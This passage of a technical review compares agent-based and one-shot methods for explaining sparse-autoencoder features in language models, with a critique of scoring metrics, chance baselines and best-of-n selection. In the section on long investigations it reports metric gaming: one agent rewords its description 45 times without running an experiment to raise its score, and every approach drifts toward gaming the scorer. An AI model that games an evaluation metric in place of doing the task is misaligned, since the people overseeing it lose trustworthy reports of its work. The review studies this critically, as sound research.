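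Studies that select difficult features by their low scores can also show an improvement that is due only to chance. Suppose every description has a true accuracy of 0.65, and researchers test each one on 20 passages. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the lowest quarter will average about 0.51. If the researchers call those features difficult and test the same descriptions on new passages, the average will return to 0.65, a gain of 14 points without any revision. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the features first and then scoring both methods on new passages.

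Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde conclude that humans may be able to understand more features than previously thought. Each feature that an agent explains successfully supports this, but the remaining features may be difficult for other reasons. For example, more experiments on the input won't help much if a feature is best described by its effect on the output. The comparison with existing methods also doesn't show that interaction caused the improvement unless those methods had a similar number of attempts.

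### How InterpAgent tests and revises

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe each round in much more detail. Their system, InterpAgent, has one part that searches for features related to a topic and another that explains them. The explaining part starts with one or more hypotheses, such as a one-shot description. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, runs them through the model, and calculates seven metrics.

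| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | How well a scorer with only the description separates five activating prompts from five others |
| Fuzzing F1 | How often a scorer accepts one or two highlighted tokens as the cause of the activation |
| Surprisal AUROC | How much better the activating prompts fit the description than the controls do, according to a language model |
| Embedding similarity | The same comparison, using an embedding model |
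| p-value | How easily chance could produce the difference in activation between the two groups of prompts |
| Cohen's d | The size of that difference, in standard deviations |
| Judge rating | How well the description fits up to ten top-activating examples, according to a language model |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The agent decides what to change based on the metrics where a description scores worst. For example, a poor detection score suggests that the description is too broad, and a poor fuzzing score suggests that it relies on the wrong cues. Each revision must differ from earlier attempts. The system then ranks the descriptions on each of the seven metrics and chooses the one with the best average rank.

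The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds but ends early when the same description stays in first place, its average rank has almost stopped improving, and new controls reveal no further counterexamples. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, the system reports both and labels the feature polysemantic.

InterpAgent can also steer the model, although this doesn't normally affect the ranking. In one example, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando raised a feature that the system had linked to Spanish language and Hispanic culture. The model's continuation of "Hello, my name is" changed from Michael, a student at the University of Iowa, to Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica.

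### A correction and a failed revision

The one-shot description of one feature in Gemma 2 2B was about expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was informal French. The original description did not mention French, and prompts written from it produced no difference in activation from the controls.

| Description | Fuzzing F1 | Cohen's d | Average rank |
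|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot: knowledge and understanding in technology | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.07 |
| Round 1: colloquial French in informal technology discussions | 0.00 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Round 2: informal French about technology and online communication | 0.75 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Round 3: informal, colloquial French in technology discussions | 0.00 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Round 4: informal French about technology, with practical usage | 0.00 | 1.39 | 3.21 |

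The correction looks real, but the ranking of the revisions is not very reliable. The descriptions from rounds 1 and 3 mean almost the same thing, yet one has a Cohen's d of 2.24 and the other −0.72. The negative value means that the prompts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. A difference this large between two similar descriptions probably comes from the particular prompts the system wrote for each.

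The appendix defines the two groups by whether the prompts activate the feature, but under that definition Cohen's d could not be negative, as it is here. The prompts seem to be grouped by what each description predicts instead. Cohen's d and the p-value, like the generation score, may therefore fail to penalise a description that is too narrow.

These two metrics also measure nearly the same thing. With n prompts in each group, the statistic behind the p-value is

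t = d × √(n/2)

so a description that ranks highly on one will usually rank highly on the other. Averaging the seven ranks effectively counts this difference twice.

A more serious problem is that the fuzzing metric could favor vague descriptions over precise ones. It is defined as how often the scorer accepts randomly highlighted tokens in activating prompts as the cause of the activation, and almost any token might fit a vague description. In ordinary fuzzing, the scorer should reject most random highlights. In the French example, only the round 2 description scored above zero on fuzzing. Without that metric, it would be practically tied with the round 1 description.

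Revision made another feature's description worse. The one-shot description covered terms related to medical research and methodologies, and had an average rank of 2.57, where lower is better. The revisions added pharmacology, geometry, compound words and eventually Spanish word forms, and had average ranks between 3.36 and 5.29. A separate hypothesis from the feature search, about code and equations, ranked best, at 2.29. InterpAgent classified the feature as polysemantic, and that classification was probably more useful than any of the revisions.

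### One baseline against four refinements

In the main experiment, a language model wrote a one-shot description of each feature from its top-activating examples, then revised it for up to four rounds. The same model did both steps, so the agent did not have the advantage of a stronger model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked all the descriptions, and a refined one came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. They interpret this as a consistent improvement over one-shot explanation.

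However, each one-shot description competed against as many as four refinements. If all five were ranked at random, a refinement would come first for 80% of features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't make this comparison with chance.

The table shows how often each description came first, as a percentage of features.

| Explainer and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
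|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

With Gemini, the one-shot description came first for 62 of 300 features, compared with 60 expected by chance. With Claude, it came first for 10 of 60, compared with 12 expected by chance. A chi-squared test checks whether counts differ by more than chance would normally produce. By this test, none of the first three rows clearly departs from equal shares (p = 0.88, 0.51 and 0.27).

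GPT-4o mini's one-shot descriptions, by contrast, ranked first nearly twice as often as chance would predict, while its first revisions rarely did. The overall figure of 64% is slightly too high because it gives a layer with 100 features the same weight as one with 1,500. Weighting every feature equally gives about 61%.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando write that improvements tend to appear in the first one or two rounds. The table only partly supports this. Gemini's first revision was its best description more often than any other version, but GPT-4o mini's first revision was its best least often. If each round generally improved the description, the final version should do best, but it did so only with Claude, and by a small margin.

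Among the features where either the one-shot or the round 4 description ranked first, the round 4 description ranked first for 14 of 24 with Claude, 40 of 81 with Gemini in layer 17, and 13 of 34 with Gemini in layer 13. With GPT-4o mini, the share was 40% in layer 17 and 32% in layer 13. This comparison is incomplete because it leaves out features where another revision ranked first, and the round 4 description may have ranked above the one-shot description on some of those.

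### Why 20% is only a rough reference

The 20% figure depends on the five descriptions being interchangeable, but the refinements often resemble one another. In the French example, all four included the same correction. If the metrics measured quality perfectly and the four refinements were equally good, there would effectively be only two candidates, and the one-shot description would have a 50% chance of being better.

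The appropriate reference is therefore probably between 20% and 50%, depending on how similar the refinements are and how much the metrics vary by chance. Gemini's 21% would be strong evidence that revision helped if the reference were 50%, but no evidence if it were 20%. Stopping early would also raise the reference, because the one-shot description would be compared with fewer refinements.

*LINE* (2026) also confirms that revisions can be repetitive. It uses a language model to propose concepts for neurons in image models, then generates pictures to test them. For a neuron related to weightlifting, the language model sometimes repeated earlier suggestions, such as "dumbbell" and "barbell". It also focused on the highest-scoring concept and neglected others that might have revealed a second meaning, so four rounds of this kind provide less variety than four independent attempts.

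Even so, in both layers, Gemini's revisions replaced its one-shot descriptions more often than GPT-4o mini's replaced its own, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando suggest that weaker models may fail to make useful revisions. This is plausible, but each model's revisions were compared with its own one-shot descriptions, so the percentages don't show which model produced the best explanations.

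### Testing the final description on new data

A fairer test would compare only the one-shot description and the final refinement. Researchers would choose the final refinement before the test and use passages that had played no part in the revisions. If the two were equally good, each would win half the time. The uncertainty in the win rate would be about ±6 percentage points with 300 features and about ±13 points with 60, so a test with 60 features could detect only a large advantage.

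New data are important because InterpAgent uses the same seven metrics to guide its revisions and to judge the results. The agent can check where a description scored badly and revise it, while the one-shot explainer cannot. The agent's better scores may come from descriptions that explain the feature better, or from descriptions fitted to the metrics.

The tests' small size adds to this problem. Detection uses only five activating prompts and five others, so missing one activating prompt reduces F1 from 1.00 to 0.89. Many descriptions get the same score, as the four French refinements did, so small differences elsewhere decide the ranking.

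Choosing the description with the highest of several noisy scores also exaggerates how good that description is. Suppose five descriptions each have a true accuracy of 0.75, and a scorer judges ten passages for each. The highest of the five scores will average about 0.90. If the researchers then test the chosen description on many new passages, it will score about 0.75.

A win rate also doesn't show how large the improvement is, because a slightly better description and one that corrects a serious error both count as one win. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report absolute accuracy for 14 neurons in a small model trained on Python code. On average, the descriptions correctly predicted a neuron's response to 75% of test prompts. Accuracy was 100% for a neuron linked to error handling, but for two others it did not exceed 50%, the level expected from guessing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando didn't test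 one-shot descriptions of the same neurons, so these figures don't show how much refinement improved accuracy.

It is also unclear whether revision helps most with difficult features. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports a gain on such features, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that the features whose one-shot description remained top-ranked were typically polysemantic or poorly defined. They also note that language models are generally worse at writing useful tests for abstract or context-dependent features. An agent may therefore have more to learn about a difficult feature but also more trouble testing it.

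### Selecting among several one-shot drafts

Even if refined descriptions clearly beat one-shot descriptions on new data, that wouldn't show that feedback from experiments was responsible, because refinement makes several attempts instead of one. Best-of-n selection, which the SAGE comparison also lacked, would control for this by keeping the best of n one-shot drafts. With four rounds of refinement, n would be five. Giving both methods the same budget would require a higher n, since InterpAgent makes about 13 model calls per feature.

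Researchers could then compare three descriptions on new passages. Suppose a single draft scores 0.70, the best of five drafts scores 0.74, and the refined description scores 0.75. Selection alone would account for 0.04 of the 0.05 improvement. Feedback would add only 0.01, which may not justify running an agent. If the best of five drafts scored 0.71 instead, most of the improvement would come from feedback.

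Selection works only if the drafts differ and the test can identify the better ones. Suppose the true accuracies of the five drafts vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Always choosing the best draft would improve accuracy by about 0.06 on average, but choosing with ten noisy judgements would improve it by only about 0.02. A best-of-n comparison therefore needs a reasonably large selection test, or it will underestimate the benefit of selection.

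Giving the explainer different examples for each draft is one way to increase variety. *MaNtLE* (2023), which explains the behaviour of classifiers, divides the examples into eight groups, writes an explanation from each, and keeps the one that best predicts the classifier's behaviour on all the examples. This procedure improved one version of the method but not another, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity among the second version's explanations. An explainer of neural features might also produce more varied drafts if it read a different sample of activating passages each time.

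### The same pipeline with and without refinement

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of refinement more directly than InterpAgent does. The system first lists patterns that might activate a neuron and groups similar ones, so it can describe several meanings separately. A language model then revises each group's description over several rounds, using earlier descriptions and their scores. The team ran the system with and without the revision step and left everything else the same.

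The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The table shows the average over four layers of each model.

| Model | Without refinement | With refinement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

Refinement improved the score in all 12 layers. Both versions started from the same grouping, so the gain must come from better descriptions of the meanings already identified, or from adapting to the score, rather than from discovering additional meanings. The result also includes the size of the improvement, not just a count of wins.

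Yet this comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of repeated attempts either, because the full version gets several descriptions per group and the version without refinement gets only one. Liu, Miao and colleagues criticise best-of-n selection for lacking feedback, but don't include it in their main comparison. The loop also optimises for the type of score that the team uses to evaluate it, so some of the gain might disappear on a different test.

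In a test of 20 Llama neurons, the scores improved little after about five rounds. The model may have used up the available feedback, but taking the best score among independent drafts would produce a similar curve. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected best of two drafts is 0.56 standard deviations above average, the best of four is 1.03 above, and the best of five is 1.16 above, so each additional draft helps less than the one before. Running NeuronScope for the same number of rounds, but hiding the earlier scores from the model that writes the revisions, would show whether that model uses them.

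## An agent, Delphi and human experts on the same 27 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne's post *Automating interpretability with agents 2* includes the kind of selection test that the earlier comparisons lack. They did the work in the Fall 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They looked for faults in Delphi's descriptions, then built an agent with tools meant to correct each kind of fault. The agent roughly matched Delphi's scores, and human experts scored much lower than both. A simple script that kept the best of several descriptions scored higher than Delphi and the agent.

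The 27 features come from one SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model from Anthropic, wrote all the automatic descriptions and was also the scorer. The agent therefore had no advantage from a stronger model, as in the SAGE comparison.

### Faults in Delphi's descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne read Delphi's descriptions of the SAE's first 50 features and compared each with one written by a person. They wanted a description to cover most of a feature's activations, take only one or two brief sentences, still fit edge cases and weak activations, make the limits of the pattern clear, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 Delphi descriptions failed at least one of these criteria.

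| Fault | Descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens, with no mention of paragraph breaks |
| Output-centric feature not recognised | 7 | Feature 11: describes the input, but the feature anticipates words like "applications" |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings", but the feature activates on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words listing markers for days of the week and time ranges |

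Feature 20 seems hard for any one-shot explainer. Neuronpedia stores four automatic descriptions of it, each by a different model, and they have little in common. One is about possessives, another about text after punctuation or uncommon symbols, and a third about mathematical or scientific notation. The fourth, by Claude Haiku 4.5, is about contractions such as "hadn't" and "I'm". Parkhamchuk and Payne call this kind of fault a lack of sensitivity. They apply the term to the description, whereas Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" for a property of the feature.

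The person who described feature 44 needed only 14 words to explain that it responds to information about time in formal event announcements. But a shorter description isn't always better. Neuronpedia's seven-word label for the same feature mentions public events and their details but leaves out time.

With 50 features, the true failure rate for this SAE could plausibly be from about a quarter to a half. The rate also depends on criteria the researchers chose and applied themselves. Only two of the descriptions were plainly wrong, and a user who cares only about what activates a feature might accept some of the others.

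Ten of the 19 faulty descriptions either missed an effect on the output or were hard to read. Detection and fuzzing aren't designed to catch either fault, so an agent could correct all ten without raising its scores.

### The agent's tools

The agent uses much the same tools as a researcher on Neuronpedia. It can look up passages from across the feature's activation range, passages that don't activate the feature, and the tokens that the feature promotes. It can also test a hypothesis in four ways:

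- *Positive tests* use new texts that should activate the feature.
- *Negative tests* use texts that should not. One feature seemed to respond to the word "video", so the agent wrote sentences about music videos. The results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general.
- *Contrastive pairs* are two texts that differ only in the supposed cause of the activation. For the same feature, an invented pair might be "The jury watched the recording" and "The jury watched the door".
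- *Break tests* use edge cases that the agent writes to try to prove its current hypothesis wrong.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found this tool the most useful of the agent's tools. They also found that varied evidence kept the agent from focusing too much on patterns that appear only at the highest activations.

The agent can steer the model and read the generated text to find output-centric features. The steering tool searches for a suitable strength, much as intervention scoring does. A setting of about 2 to 3 worked best, and higher values produced gibberish.

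The agent can also score a draft description during the run and revise it. Before finishing, it checks whether the description is broad enough, works across different subjects, and fits weak activations as well as strong ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered letting the agent write arbitrary code, but they expected that to be slower and more expensive, and a run already cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

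### Results

The comparison covers 27 features that the agent, Delphi and human experts all described. As in the work of Paulo and colleagues, the embedding score measures how similar a description is to the passages that activate the feature.

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
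| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The summary at the top of the post gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. These figures aren't comparable, because the experts' figure is their detection score and the other two are averages of all three scores. When the experts' scores are averaged the same way, they are 14 points below the agent and 16 below Delphi. These gaps are large, but much smaller than the 24 and 26 points in the summary.

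Delphi's lead over the agent is only 2.2 points and could easily be due to chance. The agent's and Delphi's scores had a correlation of 0.81 across features. If each method's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, a plausible but assumed value, the standard error of the average difference would be

12 × √(2 × (1 − 0.81)) / √27 ≈ 1.4 points

The 95% interval would then be about 2.2 ± 2.9 points, which includes zero. It also includes a small advantage for the agent.

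The test probably would not have detected the improvement the agent was meant to bring. Of the original 50 features, nine had descriptions that were factually wrong, too broad or too narrow, faults that detection and fuzzing can catch. If the agent corrected all nine, gained 10 points on each, and left the other descriptions as good as before, the average would rise by only 9/50 × 10 = 1.8 points, less than the uncertainty in a test of 27 features.

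Parkhamchuk and Payne take the high correlation as a sign that the agent and Delphi converged on similar styles of explanation. That may be true, but different styles could also produce a high correlation if some features are easy to describe and others are hard.

### Why the experts scored badly

The experts tested prompts and steered the model on Neuronpedia, and wrote their descriptions to meet the five criteria. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' descriptions the better ones, and think these descriptions scored badly because the scorer had trouble applying them.

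The paper's clearest example is feature 1. Delphi described it as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This description scored 59%.

The data on Neuronpedia support the expert's description. The feature strongly promotes "date", "far" and "bisher", a German word for "so far". A language model processes text from left to right, so it reaches "so" before "far". The feature therefore seems to help the model predict the end of the phrase. Delphi's description omits both "to date" and this effect on the output, while the expert's at least covers all three phrases.

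The expert's description covers every passage that Delphi's does, so it can't really be 38 points worse at identifying activating passages. If the scorer had applied it correctly, the only extra mistakes would have been on inactive passages containing "thus far" or "to date", which are rare. If the test used 200 passages, as Paulo and colleagues' did, Delphi's description would have led to 5 mistakes and the expert's to 82. Nearly all of the 77 extra mistakes must come from how the scorer used the description.

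The wording of the expert's explanation may account for part of the gap. The expert described which token activates the feature, but detection is tested on whole passages. "The phrases 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" would give nearly the same information in a form closer to Delphi's. Scoring this version would show how much of the gap comes from the wording, without further study of the feature.

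An expert described feature 11 as anticipating that the next token will relate to applications. This description scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. The expert seems to be right, since Neuronpedia lists "applications" and "uses" as the tokens the feature promotes most. Delphi's description can still score well because the input and the promoted tokens are closely linked. If the feature activates after "This material has many industrial", the passage probably continues with "applications", and a scorer can recognise the topic without being told what the feature does.

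Parkhamchuk and Payne say that all the automated methods produce wrong explanations for output-centric features, which they estimate at about 15% of the total. For feature 11, "incomplete" would be more accurate than "wrong", because a description that scores 85.5% predicts fairly well when the feature activates but doesn't explain the feature's effect on the output.

The case for the experts is weaker on feature 7. An expert described it as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this description scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Both scores are so far below 50% that bad luck is unlikely to explain them. If half the passages activated the feature, reversing all the scorer's answers would have given 69.5% on detection, so the description was apparently informative but led the scorer to the wrong conclusion. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the description was accurate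 in manual tests. The scorer may therefore have misinterpreted it, but the tests may also have covered only part of what the feature does. Neuronpedia's data don't settle this, because its label is about conjunctions and transitional phrases, while many of the tokens the feature promotes are fragments of computer code.

The experts also tried to cover weak activations. The strongest activations often seem to follow a clean pattern, but more than 98% of activations are weaker and look much noisier. A description that accounts for these weaker activations needs qualifications, which could make it more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply.

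Two other results suggest that the experts generally understood the features. First, their embedding score was only 1.6 points below the others, and this score doesn't require a language model to follow a complicated description, though the score may be too lenient to separate good descriptions from mediocre ones. Second, people's descriptions matched automatic ones on detection and fuzzing in the study by Paulo and colleagues. The experts here may have done so much worse because they ran tests and wrote to strict criteria, but the two studies also used different people, features and scorers.

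### Features that activate on many different tokens

Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activations that falls on its most common token. For example, a feature with 600 of its 1,000 activations on "so" has a concentration of 0.6.

The table gives the average of the three scores. The "best" column uses the highest-scoring description of each feature.

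| Concentration | Features | Delphi | Agent | Human experts | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% | 89.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% | 79.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% | 76.7% |

Scores fell as activations spread over more tokens, by 13 points for Delphi and 17 for the agent from the top row to the bottom. The trend is plausible, since a feature that mostly responds to one word is easy to describe. The exact figures are uncertain because, in a group of five, one feature scoring 20 points lower reduces the average by 4 points.

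The agent did best on the most concentrated features and trailed Delphi on the rest. If experiments mainly helped with complicated features, one would expect the opposite. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the table does not support the idea that the agent had a hidden advantage on the difficult features.

The table also doesn't support two of the post's other claims. Parkhamchuk and Payne write that any method works well on highly concentrated features, but the experts scored only 70.0% on them. They also write that the gap between methods grows as activations become more spread out, but the experts were furthest behind the best description on the most concentrated features. Delphi and the agent were about 2 points apart in all but one group, where they were 4 apart.

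### Mistakes during long investigations

The agent corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. Delphi attributed feature 6 to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. The two often occur together, in phrases like "on TV", so top-activating passages could easily suggest the wrong cause. For feature 20, the agent replaced Delphi's long lists of tokens with the main pattern and included paragraph breaks in the explanation.

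Parkhamchuk and Payne chose these features because Delphi had failed on them, so the comparison shows that the agent can help but not how often it does. They generally found the agent's descriptions shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. The agent's wrong hypotheses tended to be too specific, while Delphi's were usually vague and too broad.

Runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and the agent often failed to use its early findings, giving priority to its latest ones when it wrote the final description. Parkhamchuk and Payne added tools for saving and retrieving findings, and the result consistently improved when the agent read its saved findings before writing.

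In several runs, the agent reached a correct description partway through, then kept revising and ended with a worse one. In others, it kept refining a bad hypothesis when it should have started again. SAGE's rules for accepting and rejecting hypotheses might help with both problems, but nobody has tested them in this agent.

The run on feature 7 shows how the score could distract the agent from investigating. The agent suspected that the feature was polysemantic and tested four theories in five rounds. It then reworded its description 45 times without running another experiment, which raised the score by 2%. The final description had an embedding score of 73.1%.

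Chance alone could produce a gain of that size. An accuracy of about 73% over 200 judgements has a standard error of about 3 points. If 45 equally good versions were each tested on a different set of passages, the best score would be about 7 points above the average. The gap would be smaller if every version were tested on the same passages, but a 2% gain is still weak evidence that the last description was better than the first.

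The agent also rarely steered the model or looked at the promoted tokens, although Parkhamchuk and Payne had added these tools specifically for output-centric features. They attribute this to the scores, which didn't reward using the tools. The intervention score that Paulo and colleagues developed would have given the agent a reason to steer. A one-shot explainer could also be given the promoted tokens. EleutherAI had already called them useful for sharpening explanations, but Delphi doesn't examine them.

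### The selection script

Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a script that tried several strategies for explaining a feature and kept the highest-scoring description. The script grew out of their grouping of features by concentration, which they had hoped would let them choose a strategy for each feature. It outperformed both Delphi and the full agent.

This result resembles the best-of-n control that the SAGE and InterpAgent comparisons lacked, except that the drafts came from different strategies instead of repeated calls with the same prompt. It suggests that trying several approaches and selecting one improved these scores more than letting an agent choose its own experiments. The agent could also check its score as it worked, so both it and the script had access to the test.

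Selecting descriptions by their score always raises that score. The concentration table implies that choosing the best of the three existing descriptions for each feature would give an average of 85.5%, 1.7 points above Delphi's 83.8%, without any new descriptions. Some of that gain would probably disappear on new passages. The post doesn't give the script's score, so it isn't clear whether the script did better than this kind of selection would.

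Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried moved toward gaming the scoring method instead of producing better explanations. Their own revisions to the agent's instructions had this effect too, making its descriptions more like Delphi's because that style scored higher.

### Possible reasons for the tie

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider three possible explanations: the agent was too weak, the scores can't reflect better descriptions, or many SAE features have no clean description. These could all be true, but the evidence for each differs.

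There is good evidence that the agent was weak. It lost findings, replaced correct answers and spent much of its effort on rewording. A more capable model might do these things less. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and InterpAgent's results suggested that weaker models may gain less from revision. Running both the agent, with the same tools, and Delphi on a stronger model would test this directly.

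There is also strong evidence that the scores are limited, although it comes from only a few features. The "so far" result is hard to explain any other way, and Delphi lost no points for missing the effect of feature 11. Part of the limit may come from the scorer. The same model wrote the agent's and Delphi's descriptions and then scored them, so these may have been easier for it to apply than descriptions written by people. A different or stronger scorer might have narrowed the gap.

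The case that the features themselves limit the scores is weaker. Parkhamchuk and Payne reason that if even experts with a full set of tools can't get high scores, there may be a ceiling that no method can exceed, and they call this weak evidence that SAE quality is the limiting factor. But Delphi scored 97.5% on the "so far" feature, where the expert got 59%, so a high score was possible there. If unclear features were holding the experts back, the effect should also have been smallest where activations were most concentrated, but that is where the experts trailed the best description by the most. The drop in scores for features that activate on many tokens is better evidence, though the 77% that the post calls the best achievable score is only the best that these three sources achieved.

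All of these results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a fairly late layer in a small model with 26 layers. Paulo and colleagues found that features with a clear effect on the output were mostly in later layers. Earlier layers may therefore have a smaller share of output-centric features, and Delphi may get a smaller share of descriptions wrong in this way there.

The tie also doesn't contradict SAGE's results, because SAGE gained most on generation, which Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't measure. A generation test on the same 27 features would be most likely to show an advantage for the agent over Delphi.

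## DAFI: explaining what a feature does as well as what activates it

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had steering tools but rarely used them, because none of its scores depended on a feature's effect on the output. DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation) writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and scores both. Liu and colleagues compared it with SAGE, with a one-shot method for describing outputs, and with a general-purpose coding agent.

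### Features that activate on one concept and promote another

Features like the one that activates on business and promotes war are not rare. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. Their input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on this list. Their output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens.

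In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both. Very few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 activates on "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect on the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", although its strongest activating tokens include no form of that word. When this feature was amplified to a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. Someone who wanted the model to write about hair would not find this feature by searching for features that activate on "hair".

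### Describing a feature by the tokens it promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of giving a one-shot explainer evidence about a feature's effect on the model's output. One is TokenChange, introduced earlier, which averages the change in each token's logit (the raw number from which the model computes the token's probability) over 32 random prompts. The explainer then receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

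The other method, VocabProj, doesn't run the model at all. It calculates

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the table that the model uses to turn its last activations into a logit for every token. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. This ignores anything that later layers do with the feature, and it worked less well in early layers.

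The table shows the share of descriptions that passed their steering test, where guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

| SAE features | Top-activating examples | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% |

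On Gemma, evidence about the output added 6 to 7 points. On GPT-2, the differences were within or close to the margin of error, which was 2 to 3 points for each figure. Output-based descriptions didn't do better on GPT-2's residual stream, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that they did better on this test across all models.

These descriptions were much worse at predicting what activates a feature. For the Llama features in the table, 56% of descriptions written from top-activating examples passed the activation test, compared with 25% for TokenChange and 20% for VocabProj. Descriptions written from all three kinds of evidence scored 63% on the activation test and 52% on the output test. A single call can therefore describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does fairly well if it receives evidence about both. Some of the gain on the activation test may come from longer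 descriptions, which give the writing model more chances to include a token that activates the feature.

Evidence about the output can also help with features that never activate in the sampled text. For each of 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the promoted and suppressed tokens to write up to 1,600 prompts. At least one prompt activated the feature for 62% of the residual-stream features, but for only 9% of the MLP features. With so many prompts, some of these successes may be due more to the number of attempts than to the descriptions.

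### DAFI's three hypotheses

DAFI writes separate hypotheses about the input, the output and the relation between them. In the paper's running example, a feature activates on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The input hypothesis is about cats, and the output hypothesis is about affectionate words. The third hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues call the functional interpretation, is that the feature makes the model's language more affectionate when the text mentions cats.

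The Input score combines two measurements. A language model writes some texts that should activate the feature according to the hypothesis, and some near misses that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and B is the share of the near misses that doesn't, then

Input score = 2AB / (A + B)

This is the harmonic mean of A and B, which is low if either is low. Unlike the generation score, it can penalise descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a description of the feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" mentions only "don't". All five texts written from it activate the feature, so A is 1.00. If two of the five near misses contain "won't stop", they activate it too, so B is 0.60 and the Input score is 0.75.

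To compute the Output score, DAFI amplifies the feature in a text that activates it and records the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. A judge model marks the tokens that match the output hypothesis.

Output score = (increases that match − decreases that match) / (all increases)

Suppose amplifying the cat feature raises "cute" by 4, "lovely" by 3 and "2019" by 3, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The hypothesis "affectionate words" matches 7 of the 10 points of increase, so it scores 0.70. The hypothesis "words for an animal's character" also matches "fierce", so 2 points are subtracted and it scores 0.50. An earlier version of the score did not subtract points for matching lowered tokens, and Liu and colleagues found that a vague hypothesis could score well by covering every promoted token.

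A judge model rates the functional interpretation from 1 (no supported relation) to 5 (a strongly supported relation). A feature passes all three tests if A and B are each at least 0.8, the Output score is at least 0.5 and the functional rating is at least 4.

### Tools and repairs

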